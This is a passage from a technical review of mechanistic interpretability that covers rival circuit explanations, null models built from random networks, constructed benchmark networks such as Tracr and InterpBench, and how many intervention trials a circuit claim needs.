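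Stander and colleagues also found in their own tests that, in more than 99% of neurons across 228 networks, activations varied less once they grouped the reorderings by coset. When they removed the neurons without this pattern from the 128 networks trained on five items, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them. They then changed the networks in other ways, and the coset account correctly predicted the results.

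Those interventions turned out to be weak evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller group that could supply useful cosets, so the networks could not be using the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, reordering five items | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
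| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative sums positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change greatly reduced the loss. This had seemed especially strong evidence for the coset account, because Stander and colleagues thought the matrix account did not predict it. But the change also reduced the loss in the clock networks. Although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the results did not favour it over other algorithms.

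### The structure both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues found that each earlier account was right about individual neurons but did not fully explain how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues had not specified the neurons' values closely enough to guarantee the right answer. For example, a neuron's two inputs should cancel only when the item ends up in the place being checked, but many of the values their account allows would also nearly cancel in other cases.

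The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange. For the 4 × 4 matrices, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and multiplying them by any of the matrices only changes their order. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′. If ρ(x) and ρ(y) are the matrices for the two inputs, the neuron receives

bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′

where a is now a fixed direction that all of these neurons share. If the result is positive, the neuron changes the score of each possible answer z by −bᵀρ(z)b′ times that result. A complete set has 25 such pairs.

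This structure explains both earlier findings. The neuron's weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, because every reordering that moves b to the same vector gives the same value.

The explanation also accounts for why networks learn the group's second representation by 4 × 4 matrices much less often than the first, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The second representation's smallest set contains ten vectors instead of five, so a complete version needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Wu and colleagues already knew about the difference in frequency, so this is not a new prediction, but they had not built the explanation to fit it.

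Most importantly, the structure implies that the right answer's margin over the other answers is the same for every pair of inputs, because changing the inputs only rearranges the vectors, and the sum over all pairs stays the same if the possible answers are rearranged to match. The matrix account also implies an equal margin, but only if the hidden layer actually multiplies the matrices. The new explanation derives the equal margin from the neurons' weights, which makes a short proof possible.

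### Where the proof failed

For the proof, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Since its margin is the same for every input, they need to run it only once. They then calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones on each input. If this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must give the right answer.

The method was tested on 100 networks trained to reorder five items. Proving a guarantee on a network's accuracy took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The saving is modest but would grow with the size of the group. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest.

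A guarantee of 0% does not show that an explanation is false, because the proof's assumptions may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues say this about their attempt to turn the coset account into a proof, which guaranteed 0% for every network. When their own proof failed, however, they inspected the networks and found that many did differ from the explanation, in two ways.

In some networks, the direction a differed between neurons, so the margin could vary between inputs and running the idealised network once was no longer enough. These networks also tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests training had reached a poorer solution. In other networks, some of the 25 pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect these networks approximate the full sum with fewer neurons, much as networks do in the second algorithm for modular addition, but they did not confirm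 this.

Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks, including those for which the proof failed, had both the matrix pattern that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues reported, so checking for either pattern would not have revealed that the networks combine their neurons in different ways.

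## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

For networks that reorder five items, the published evidence fitted both the matrix account and the coset account, although the two describe different computations. This is an example of non-identifiability, a term Méloux and colleagues borrow from statistics for cases where the evidence fits more than one explanation. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place one algorithm in different parts of the network. Descriptions at different levels of abstraction are not incompatible in this sense.

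### The smallest case

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is A OR B, so it always equals X.

Suppose we use zero ablation to test whether each possible circuit is sufficient. If the circuit is A alone, B becomes 0 and the output still equals X. The output also equals X for B alone and for both nodes together, so all three circuits pass perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates the only complete description, which includes both nodes, and leaves a tie between A and B. No other measure of simplicity can break the tie without arbitrarily favouring one node, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

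Changing one node at a time does separate the three circuits:

| Input | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction of A alone | Prediction of B alone | Prediction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes gets both answers right. The first intervention is an interchange intervention, because A equals 1 on the donor input X = 1. The second is the completeness test described earlier.

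Adding interventions can only shorten the list of surviving explanations. We knew which interventions to try in this network, but in a large one, a backup pathway may become active only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

Philosophers call it overdetermination when each of several causes would have been enough to produce an effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from underspecification, where the permitted explanations are so flexible that many fit. The main remedy for overdetermination is more interventions, while underspecification mainly calls for a narrower class of explanations. The theorem that an unrestricted mapping can match the network to any algorithm that solves the task looks like an extreme case of underspecification.

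### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for them to try every circuit. They ran each circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 of them gave the correct output for every test input.

They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each neuron in a circuit. The 85 circuits had 535.8 complete interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all. (A diagram in the same paper gives 25 interpretations, but the text uses the larger figures.)

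The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They found 56 ways to write XOR with up to three levels of gates, and tested two of them:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. This is more troubling than the 85 circuits, because measuring IIA already involves intervening on intermediate results. Interchange interventions settled the OR example, but they test one hypothesis at a time, and a perfect score for one algorithm does not rule out a perfect score for another.

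Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

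The counts are high partly because XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The numbers therefore don't carry over to language models. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

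### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but finding two that produce the same behaviour is enough to show that the circuit for that behaviour is not unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits that both complete the indirect object identification (IOI) task with perfect accuracy and overlap by only 4.1%. It argues that much circuit research implicitly assumes that a single mechanism, or nearly a single one, produces each behaviour.

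Another approach tests every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, this made the models rank the simpler question's answer, such as "Simba", above the original question's answer. Replacing 12 random neurons never did.

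Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons each changed the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases in which the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

Two separate groups of neurons that can each change the model's answer need not be two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so suppose that each of 12 neurons reduces the original answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups that each change it. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs. Researchers who report that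 a group of neurons changes an answer should therefore also report the original lead and the size of the smallest group that would have changed it.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

Two researchers can also find different circuits by making different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act motivated the study. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and a document based on a circuit is of little use if a second analyst would write something incompatible.

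Mahale combined published options for seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted inputs, the metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Excluding one objective that would not run left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, the threshold rule selected no circuit. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 circuits from the remaining combinations into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread.

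The main result is the probability that two analyses drawn at random lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produced a given statement, and the sum runs over the statements. If 60 of 100 analyses produced one statement and the other 40 produced another, F would be about 48%. Mahale found an F of 73.2%; the maximum for nine possible statements is about 89%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a widely distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers.

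Agreeing on one setting would not fix this. The metric was the most influential setting, and F was still 59.4% among analyses that used the same metric.

Much of the disagreement, though, comes from differences in circuit size. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, while 2,067 had 10,000. Every circuit with at least 5,000 connections led to the statement about early layers, but random circuits of that size also all led to a single statement, so the agreement is not evidence for the statement. Among circuits of equal size, F fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The search therefore finds real information about the model, but two analysts with circuits of the same size would still disagree more than a quarter of the time.

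### Different circuits that perform alike

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition, and took three samples for each, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

The circuits differed in structure. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

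To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. In the 160-million-parameter model, the added connections raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on their own condition and by 28 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the connections' own condition. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of a circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest.

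Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. In those networks, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. They also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement and got similar results.

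Their swaps of activations between bands are weaker evidence. The donor's answer replaced the base's in at least 94% of cases in every model except the smallest, but they swapped the whole residual stream at the last token in a late layer. The residual stream may already contain the finished answer by that layer. If so, the swap would succeed however the model had computed the answer.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

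Mahale reports that the IOI circuits do not behave alike, while Makou and colleagues report that theirs do. Their results differ partly because they compared different circuits.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues, without the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Seven analysis choices | How common the words are, and the sample |
| How circuits qualified | The threshold rule selected at least one connection | One threshold per model, chosen for small size and faithfulness |
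| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, rising with size | 88% to 96% |
| Inputs on which two circuits were both right or both wrong | 52% to 92%, rising with size | 78% to 93% |
| The same, if their errors were unrelated | About 50% to 90% | About 79% to 92% |

The last row follows from the accuracies. Two circuits that are each right 92% of the time will agree on about 85% of inputs even if their errors are unrelated (0.92² + 0.08² = 0.85). Mahale corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, and found a value of 0.015. Makou and colleagues reported agreement without a correction, but their figures are also close to what chance predicts, so the two sets of results hardly conflict on this measure.

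A kappa near zero also does not show that the model contains many mechanisms, because two circuits can contain the same mechanism but leave out different things. The smallest IOI circuits are right about as often as random guessing between two names. The largest are right 95% of the time, but the full model scores the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences. Most of the largest circuits' errors must therefore come from what they leave out or from the replacement activations.

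The transfer results and the shared connections are better evidence that circuits do the same work, but they cover only changes in the words and the sample. Makou and colleagues mostly held the method fixed, while Mahale's study varied it. Someone could connect the two studies by checking whether Mahale's accurate circuits share a core that performs the task on its own.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

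A circuit can pass a necessity test because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this rival explanation on six tasks and five models. They asked whether circuits are consistent (the same parts recur across inputs for one task) and specific (removing a circuit harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does).

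For each of 1,000 inputs, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the inputs. With parts scored by the method EAP-IG, the results were:

| Parts of the circuit | Share of each input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another's (average) |
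|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs but almost completely unspecific to their tasks. Removing the circuit for addition damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one input to the next.

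Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and a similar method, RelP, shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who used only EAP-IG might take the stable components for the task's mechanism, when they partly reflect what EAP-IG tends to select.

### When two explanations are the same

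Some apparent rivals are the same explanation in different words. For example, a variable that is true when two items match carries the same information as one that is true when they differ. Méloux and colleagues left such relabellings out of their counts. Explanations with different numbers of variables are harder to compare.

Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose output matches the circuit's to within a stated error. Every circuit therefore has at least one interpretation, the circuit itself, but that one explains nothing. Interpretations also cannot be unique, because choosing different variables or a different mapping produces another one, so it is pointless to ask whether an interpretation is unique until the researcher has fixed the level of detail.

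One way to compare two interpretations is to compare the activations of networks that implement them, rather than their descriptions, as in an experiment with sorting and counting. If nobody can tell the networks apart this way, there is little reason to treat the interpretations as rivals. The method needs example networks for each interpretation, which are easy to build for sorting ten numbers but not for most of what a language model does.

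### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers disagree about how much non-identifiability matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, and several explanations can meet that standard. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On a realist view, a network carries out one particular algorithm, and the aim is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view but points out that realists have even more reason to worry about rival explanations, because they need evidence that singles out one.

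Preferring simpler explanations does not give realists a unique one. The OR network has two equally small circuits, and the sparsest explanation in the XOR experiments was not unique either. Even when two completely different explanations differ in size by a single neuron, that is a poor reason to dismiss the larger one.

The pragmatic view has its own problem, because "predict and control" is vague. In the OR network, a circuit containing only A is adequate for predicting the output from X. But someone who relied on it to switch the behaviour off would disable A and see no change. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on which predictions and kinds of control it has to support.

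*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure errors. It is then a matter of fact which explanation does best, and if several tie, the difference between them doesn't matter for those questions. This settles much of the dispute but not all of it, because people often want an explanation so that they can anticipate situations nobody thought to list. Rivals that agree on every listed question may disagree about those situations, which is a practical reason to keep trying to distinguish between them.

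### Searching for rivals and reporting them

A tester who has one explanation that passes can look for others in the following way:

1. Repeat the search with new samples, another search method and other reasonable settings. Discard circuits that perform the task badly, since they explain nothing.
2. Search again with the first circuit's components excluded. In the OR network, excluding A leads straight to B.
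3. Score at least one other algorithm, with the same kind of mapping and the same amount of tuning.
4. For each pair of explanations that still pass, find an input or intervention for which they predict different outputs, and run it.

Faithfulness scores cannot replace the last step. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized EAP-IG circuits and found that, with mean ablation, the behaviourally worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 46% of pairs, so the score was little better than chance at identifying the better circuit.

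Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the connections that most of them select. They warn against testing a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components. Doing so raised the accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, because it included connections that the search had rejected.

The report should then show how much of the search supports the claim. Mahale proposes publishing the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement, and accepting the statement only if that share reaches a threshold set in advance. The IOI statement's share was 41.1%, below the 80% minimum under the loosest standard Mahale considered. The share depends on which analyses count as defensible, so the list of analyses has to be public too. The list should probably also exclude circuits that fail at the task, which Mahale's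 list included.

Some rival explanations will remain untested, so the claim rests on assumptions about them. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to disclose such assumptions and lists three behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the property of interest. For the OR network, a researcher who had run only the sufficiency test should write that A alone or B alone is enough to produce the output, and that the test cannot show whether the network uses one or both.

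## Controls, reference networks and the number of trials

An explanation's score may be due to how researchers tested it, even if they have ruled out every rival explanation. A method's results are not evidence if it returns an explanation for every network, even one with nothing to explain, or if it misses the mechanism in a network whose program we know. A score is also not evidence if it comes from so few trials that luck could account for it.

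### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some spots in its brain seemed to predict the emotions shown. The analysis tested each spot separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 1,000 unrelated spots are tested at the usual 5% level, about 50 will seem to respond by chance.

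*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has similar problems, and demonstrates one with a BERT model that has random weights and so has learned nothing about sentiment. The model processes 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, some of the main directions along which the activations vary correlate with whether the review is positive, at the 5% level, and a probe trained on the activations predicts this better than chance.

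Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, presumably because even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the prompts, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
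- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, for example, and reports that the network computes it.

The BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparison with a null model exposes many mismatches, but neither helps with non-identifiability.

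### Comparing with a random network

To use random networks as null models, the researcher gives the same architecture new random weights B times and repeats the whole analysis on each copy. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

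*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three sets of probes, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

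The remaining probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the final layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. So training the layers added something, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

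Full randomisation is only one possible null model. The paper lists several others, and what each one changes determines which question it can answer.

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Would the architecture give this result without training? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| New random weights in one block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
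| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Did the result appear before the network learned the task? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the method find a pattern for any labels? |

Most of these controls take little compute, and none requires further training if the network is already trained. But outperforming a random network is an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison is worth making for learned mappings, which reached an IIA of over 80% in random networks on the equality task. It is less useful for faithfulness, because that metric divides by the full model's score, and a random network's score on the task is close to zero. A better control for a claim about an algorithm is a network that performs the task in a known way.

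### Networks compiled from programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on single positions become MLP blocks, and operations that combine positions become attention heads. This program, which Miller and colleagues used to compare ablation methods, computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x":

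```
is_x       = tokens == "x"
previous   = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(previous, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
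5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Combine the pieces into weight matrices.

The resulting network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embeddings, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. An MLP block computes `is_x` and an attention head computes `frac_prevs`. A researcher can therefore check an explanation of this network against the correct one.

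But compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Sun and Toneva add that attention in these networks is all-or-nothing and that the networks contain only the components the program needs, so a discovery method has little to reject.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) showed how regular the weights of Tracr transformers are by training a model to recover the program from them. The model recovered the exact program for more than 30% of test networks, and more than 70% of its programs always gave the same outputs as the original. Thurnherr and Riesen count every program with matching outputs as valid, which is too generous if the aim is to recover the mechanism, because different algorithms, such as sorting and counting, can give the same outputs.

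### Networks trained to follow an algorithm

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks that have a known algorithm but look more like ordinary ones. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training penalised three kinds of error:

- An interchange intervention on one of the program's variables gives an answer the program does not predict.
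- The researchers swap the activations of a component that the program does not use, and the answer changes.
- The network gives a wrong answer in an ordinary run.

Gupta and colleagues added the second penalty to an earlier method. When they left it out, other components also influenced the answer, even in networks that passed every swap of the program's variables. They trained their 16 main networks with the penalty until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data.

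Someone builds the algorithm into a Tracr network, but our only evidence for an InterpBench network's algorithm is that the network passes these swaps. Its "known" circuit is therefore well supported but not certain, like any explanation that passes such a test. Gupta and colleagues found that mean ablation changed the output only when applied inside the circuits, but zero ablation also changed it when applied outside them. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, or only that zero ablation is unreliable.

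### Scores on the constructed networks

Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on the 16 main networks. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, did significantly better than EAP and both versions of Subnetwork Probing, but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn what to keep. ACDC scored higher than the version that selects whole components in about 74% of pairings. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between these two methods.

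It is less clear how far this applies to ordinarily trained networks. In favour of InterpBench, the weights of its networks are distributed much like those of ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on 11 tasks at various thresholds and found that, when they ablated whatever it rejected, the accuracy of InterpBench networks followed that of ordinarily trained networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr networks did.

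But each InterpBench network is tiny and performs only one task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results in large models. This argument is doubtful for some methods. Gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor results of EAP and Subnetwork Probing. A method that fails for that reason could still work well on a network with ordinary gradients.

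*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components of a circuit, but not whether it explains what they do. It uses InterpBench to build a benchmark for those explanations. Constructed networks are especially useful when a language model writes the explanations, because the model may have memorised the published explanation of a famous circuit.

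### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, mostly use ordinarily trained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so they score methods by faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. They plot faithfulness against size and calculate two numbers:

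- **CPR** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but CMD is 0.5. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the algorithm behind it.

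*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents MAttr, the leading entry on the leaderboard in September 2026. MAttr ranks a model's parts by training on circuits of randomly chosen sizes. At each step, it replaces activations outside the top-ranked parts with a donor's and adjusts the ranking to preserve the answer. It averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

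Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues note that overshooting at some sizes can hide failures at others, and that large circuits contribute most of the area. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

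In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr with their own JuntaLearner on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. JuntaLearner's values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1 and MAttr's to 1.0, out of a possible 12. The comparison used the public test set and circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, whereas the leaderboard entry is made of connections. MAttr did find faithful small circuits sooner. But CMD is the more relevant score for someone testing an explanation, and first place on the leaderboard is weak evidence that a circuit resembles the model's own computation. CMD is not conclusive either, because it is based on faithfulness, which Geng and colleagues found can favour the worse of two circuits.

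MAttr belongs to the same family of methods as Subnetwork Probing, which performed worse than ACDC on InterpBench. The methods and scores differ too much for a direct comparison, but this is a reason not to assume that rankings carry over from constructed networks.

MIB's other track tests methods for finding where a variable is stored. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best, and that features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many rarely active parts, did no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods. Like any result from a non-linear mapping, these improvements need to be compared with a null model before anyone draws strong conclusions from them.

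### Sampling error

A perfectly designed test can still mislead if it includes too few trials. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a margin of error for the average of n independent trials, each scored between 0 and 1:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the probability that the true average lies outside the margin. With δ = 0.05 and 100 swaps, the margin is 14 percentage points, so an IIA of 90% is compatible with a true value of 76%. If each swap simply passes or fails, an exact calculation gives a narrower range, from 82% to 95%. That is still too wide to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

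These margins hold only if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose the task has true-or-false answers and a site is unrelated to its variable, so each swap succeeds half the time. A researcher checks whether all of the first 5 swaps succeed, then at least 7 of the first 8, then at least 9 of the first 11, and stops and accepts the site as soon as one check passes. Each check alone would wrongly accept the site 3–4% of the time, but this procedure wrongly accepts it 6.3% of the time, and further checks would raise this figure.

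One solution is a confidence sequence, a series of margins that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version replaces δ in the formula with 6δ/(π²n²), which shares the permitted error among all possible stopping points. The price is a wider margin:

| Swaps | Margin if the number is fixed in advance | Margin valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
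| 100 | 14 points | 26 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 9.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

Asiaee also describes a version that needs fewer trials when results vary little between them. In his experiments, it cut the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30. Researchers can concentrate on inputs where the explanation seems to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original distribution.

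### What a certificate costs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate how many trials a claim requires. They define a certificate as a rule that may stop after any trial and declare the claim true, and that does so wrongly with probability at most α, whatever the network. A certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

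ln(1/α) / D*

trials. D* is the amount of information per trial that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false, assuming the researcher chooses the most informative trials available. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. This would be the case for someone who wants to know whether a network sorts or counts but may only give it ordinary lists.

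For a claim that one fixed set of heads has a success rate above c, when its true rate is p,

D* = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

If p is 0.95 and c is 0.90, D* is 0.0167. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 3.00, so the certificate needs at least 180 trials on average. If p is only 0.91, the gap between p and c is five times smaller, and the minimum rises by a factor of about 29, to about 5,200 trials.

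Researchers usually skip this and report the rate they observe. He et al. tested this practice on claims about the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to the IOI task in six GPT-2 models. A set counts as carrying the answer if replacing its outputs at the last token with a donor's makes the model prefer the donor's answer often enough. When the true rate was half a percentage point too low for the claim to hold, estimates from 100 prompts supported the claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts 16% of the time. Sampling error alone would produce a figure close to 38%, because a set with a true rate of 89.5% will exceed 90% in a little under 40% of batches of 100. The certificates never confirmed a claim that was false by this half point in 3,600 attempts.

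He and colleagues then used certificates on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the first trial, they registered each claim and the number of interventions they predicted it would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

He and colleagues chose their claims after a pilot study had suggested they would pass, so the success rate does not mean that 99% of published circuit claims are true. The certificate also establishes only where the answer passes through, not how the model works it out, because heads that transfer the answer at the last token may only be relaying it. Showing that no smaller set of heads would do takes many more interventions. Ruling out every single head in a model took about 1,000, and ruling out every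 pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

### Variation that more trials do not remove

Some variation comes from searching for a circuit rather than from testing it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the effect of drawing new prompts of the same kind from the effect of rewording prompts.

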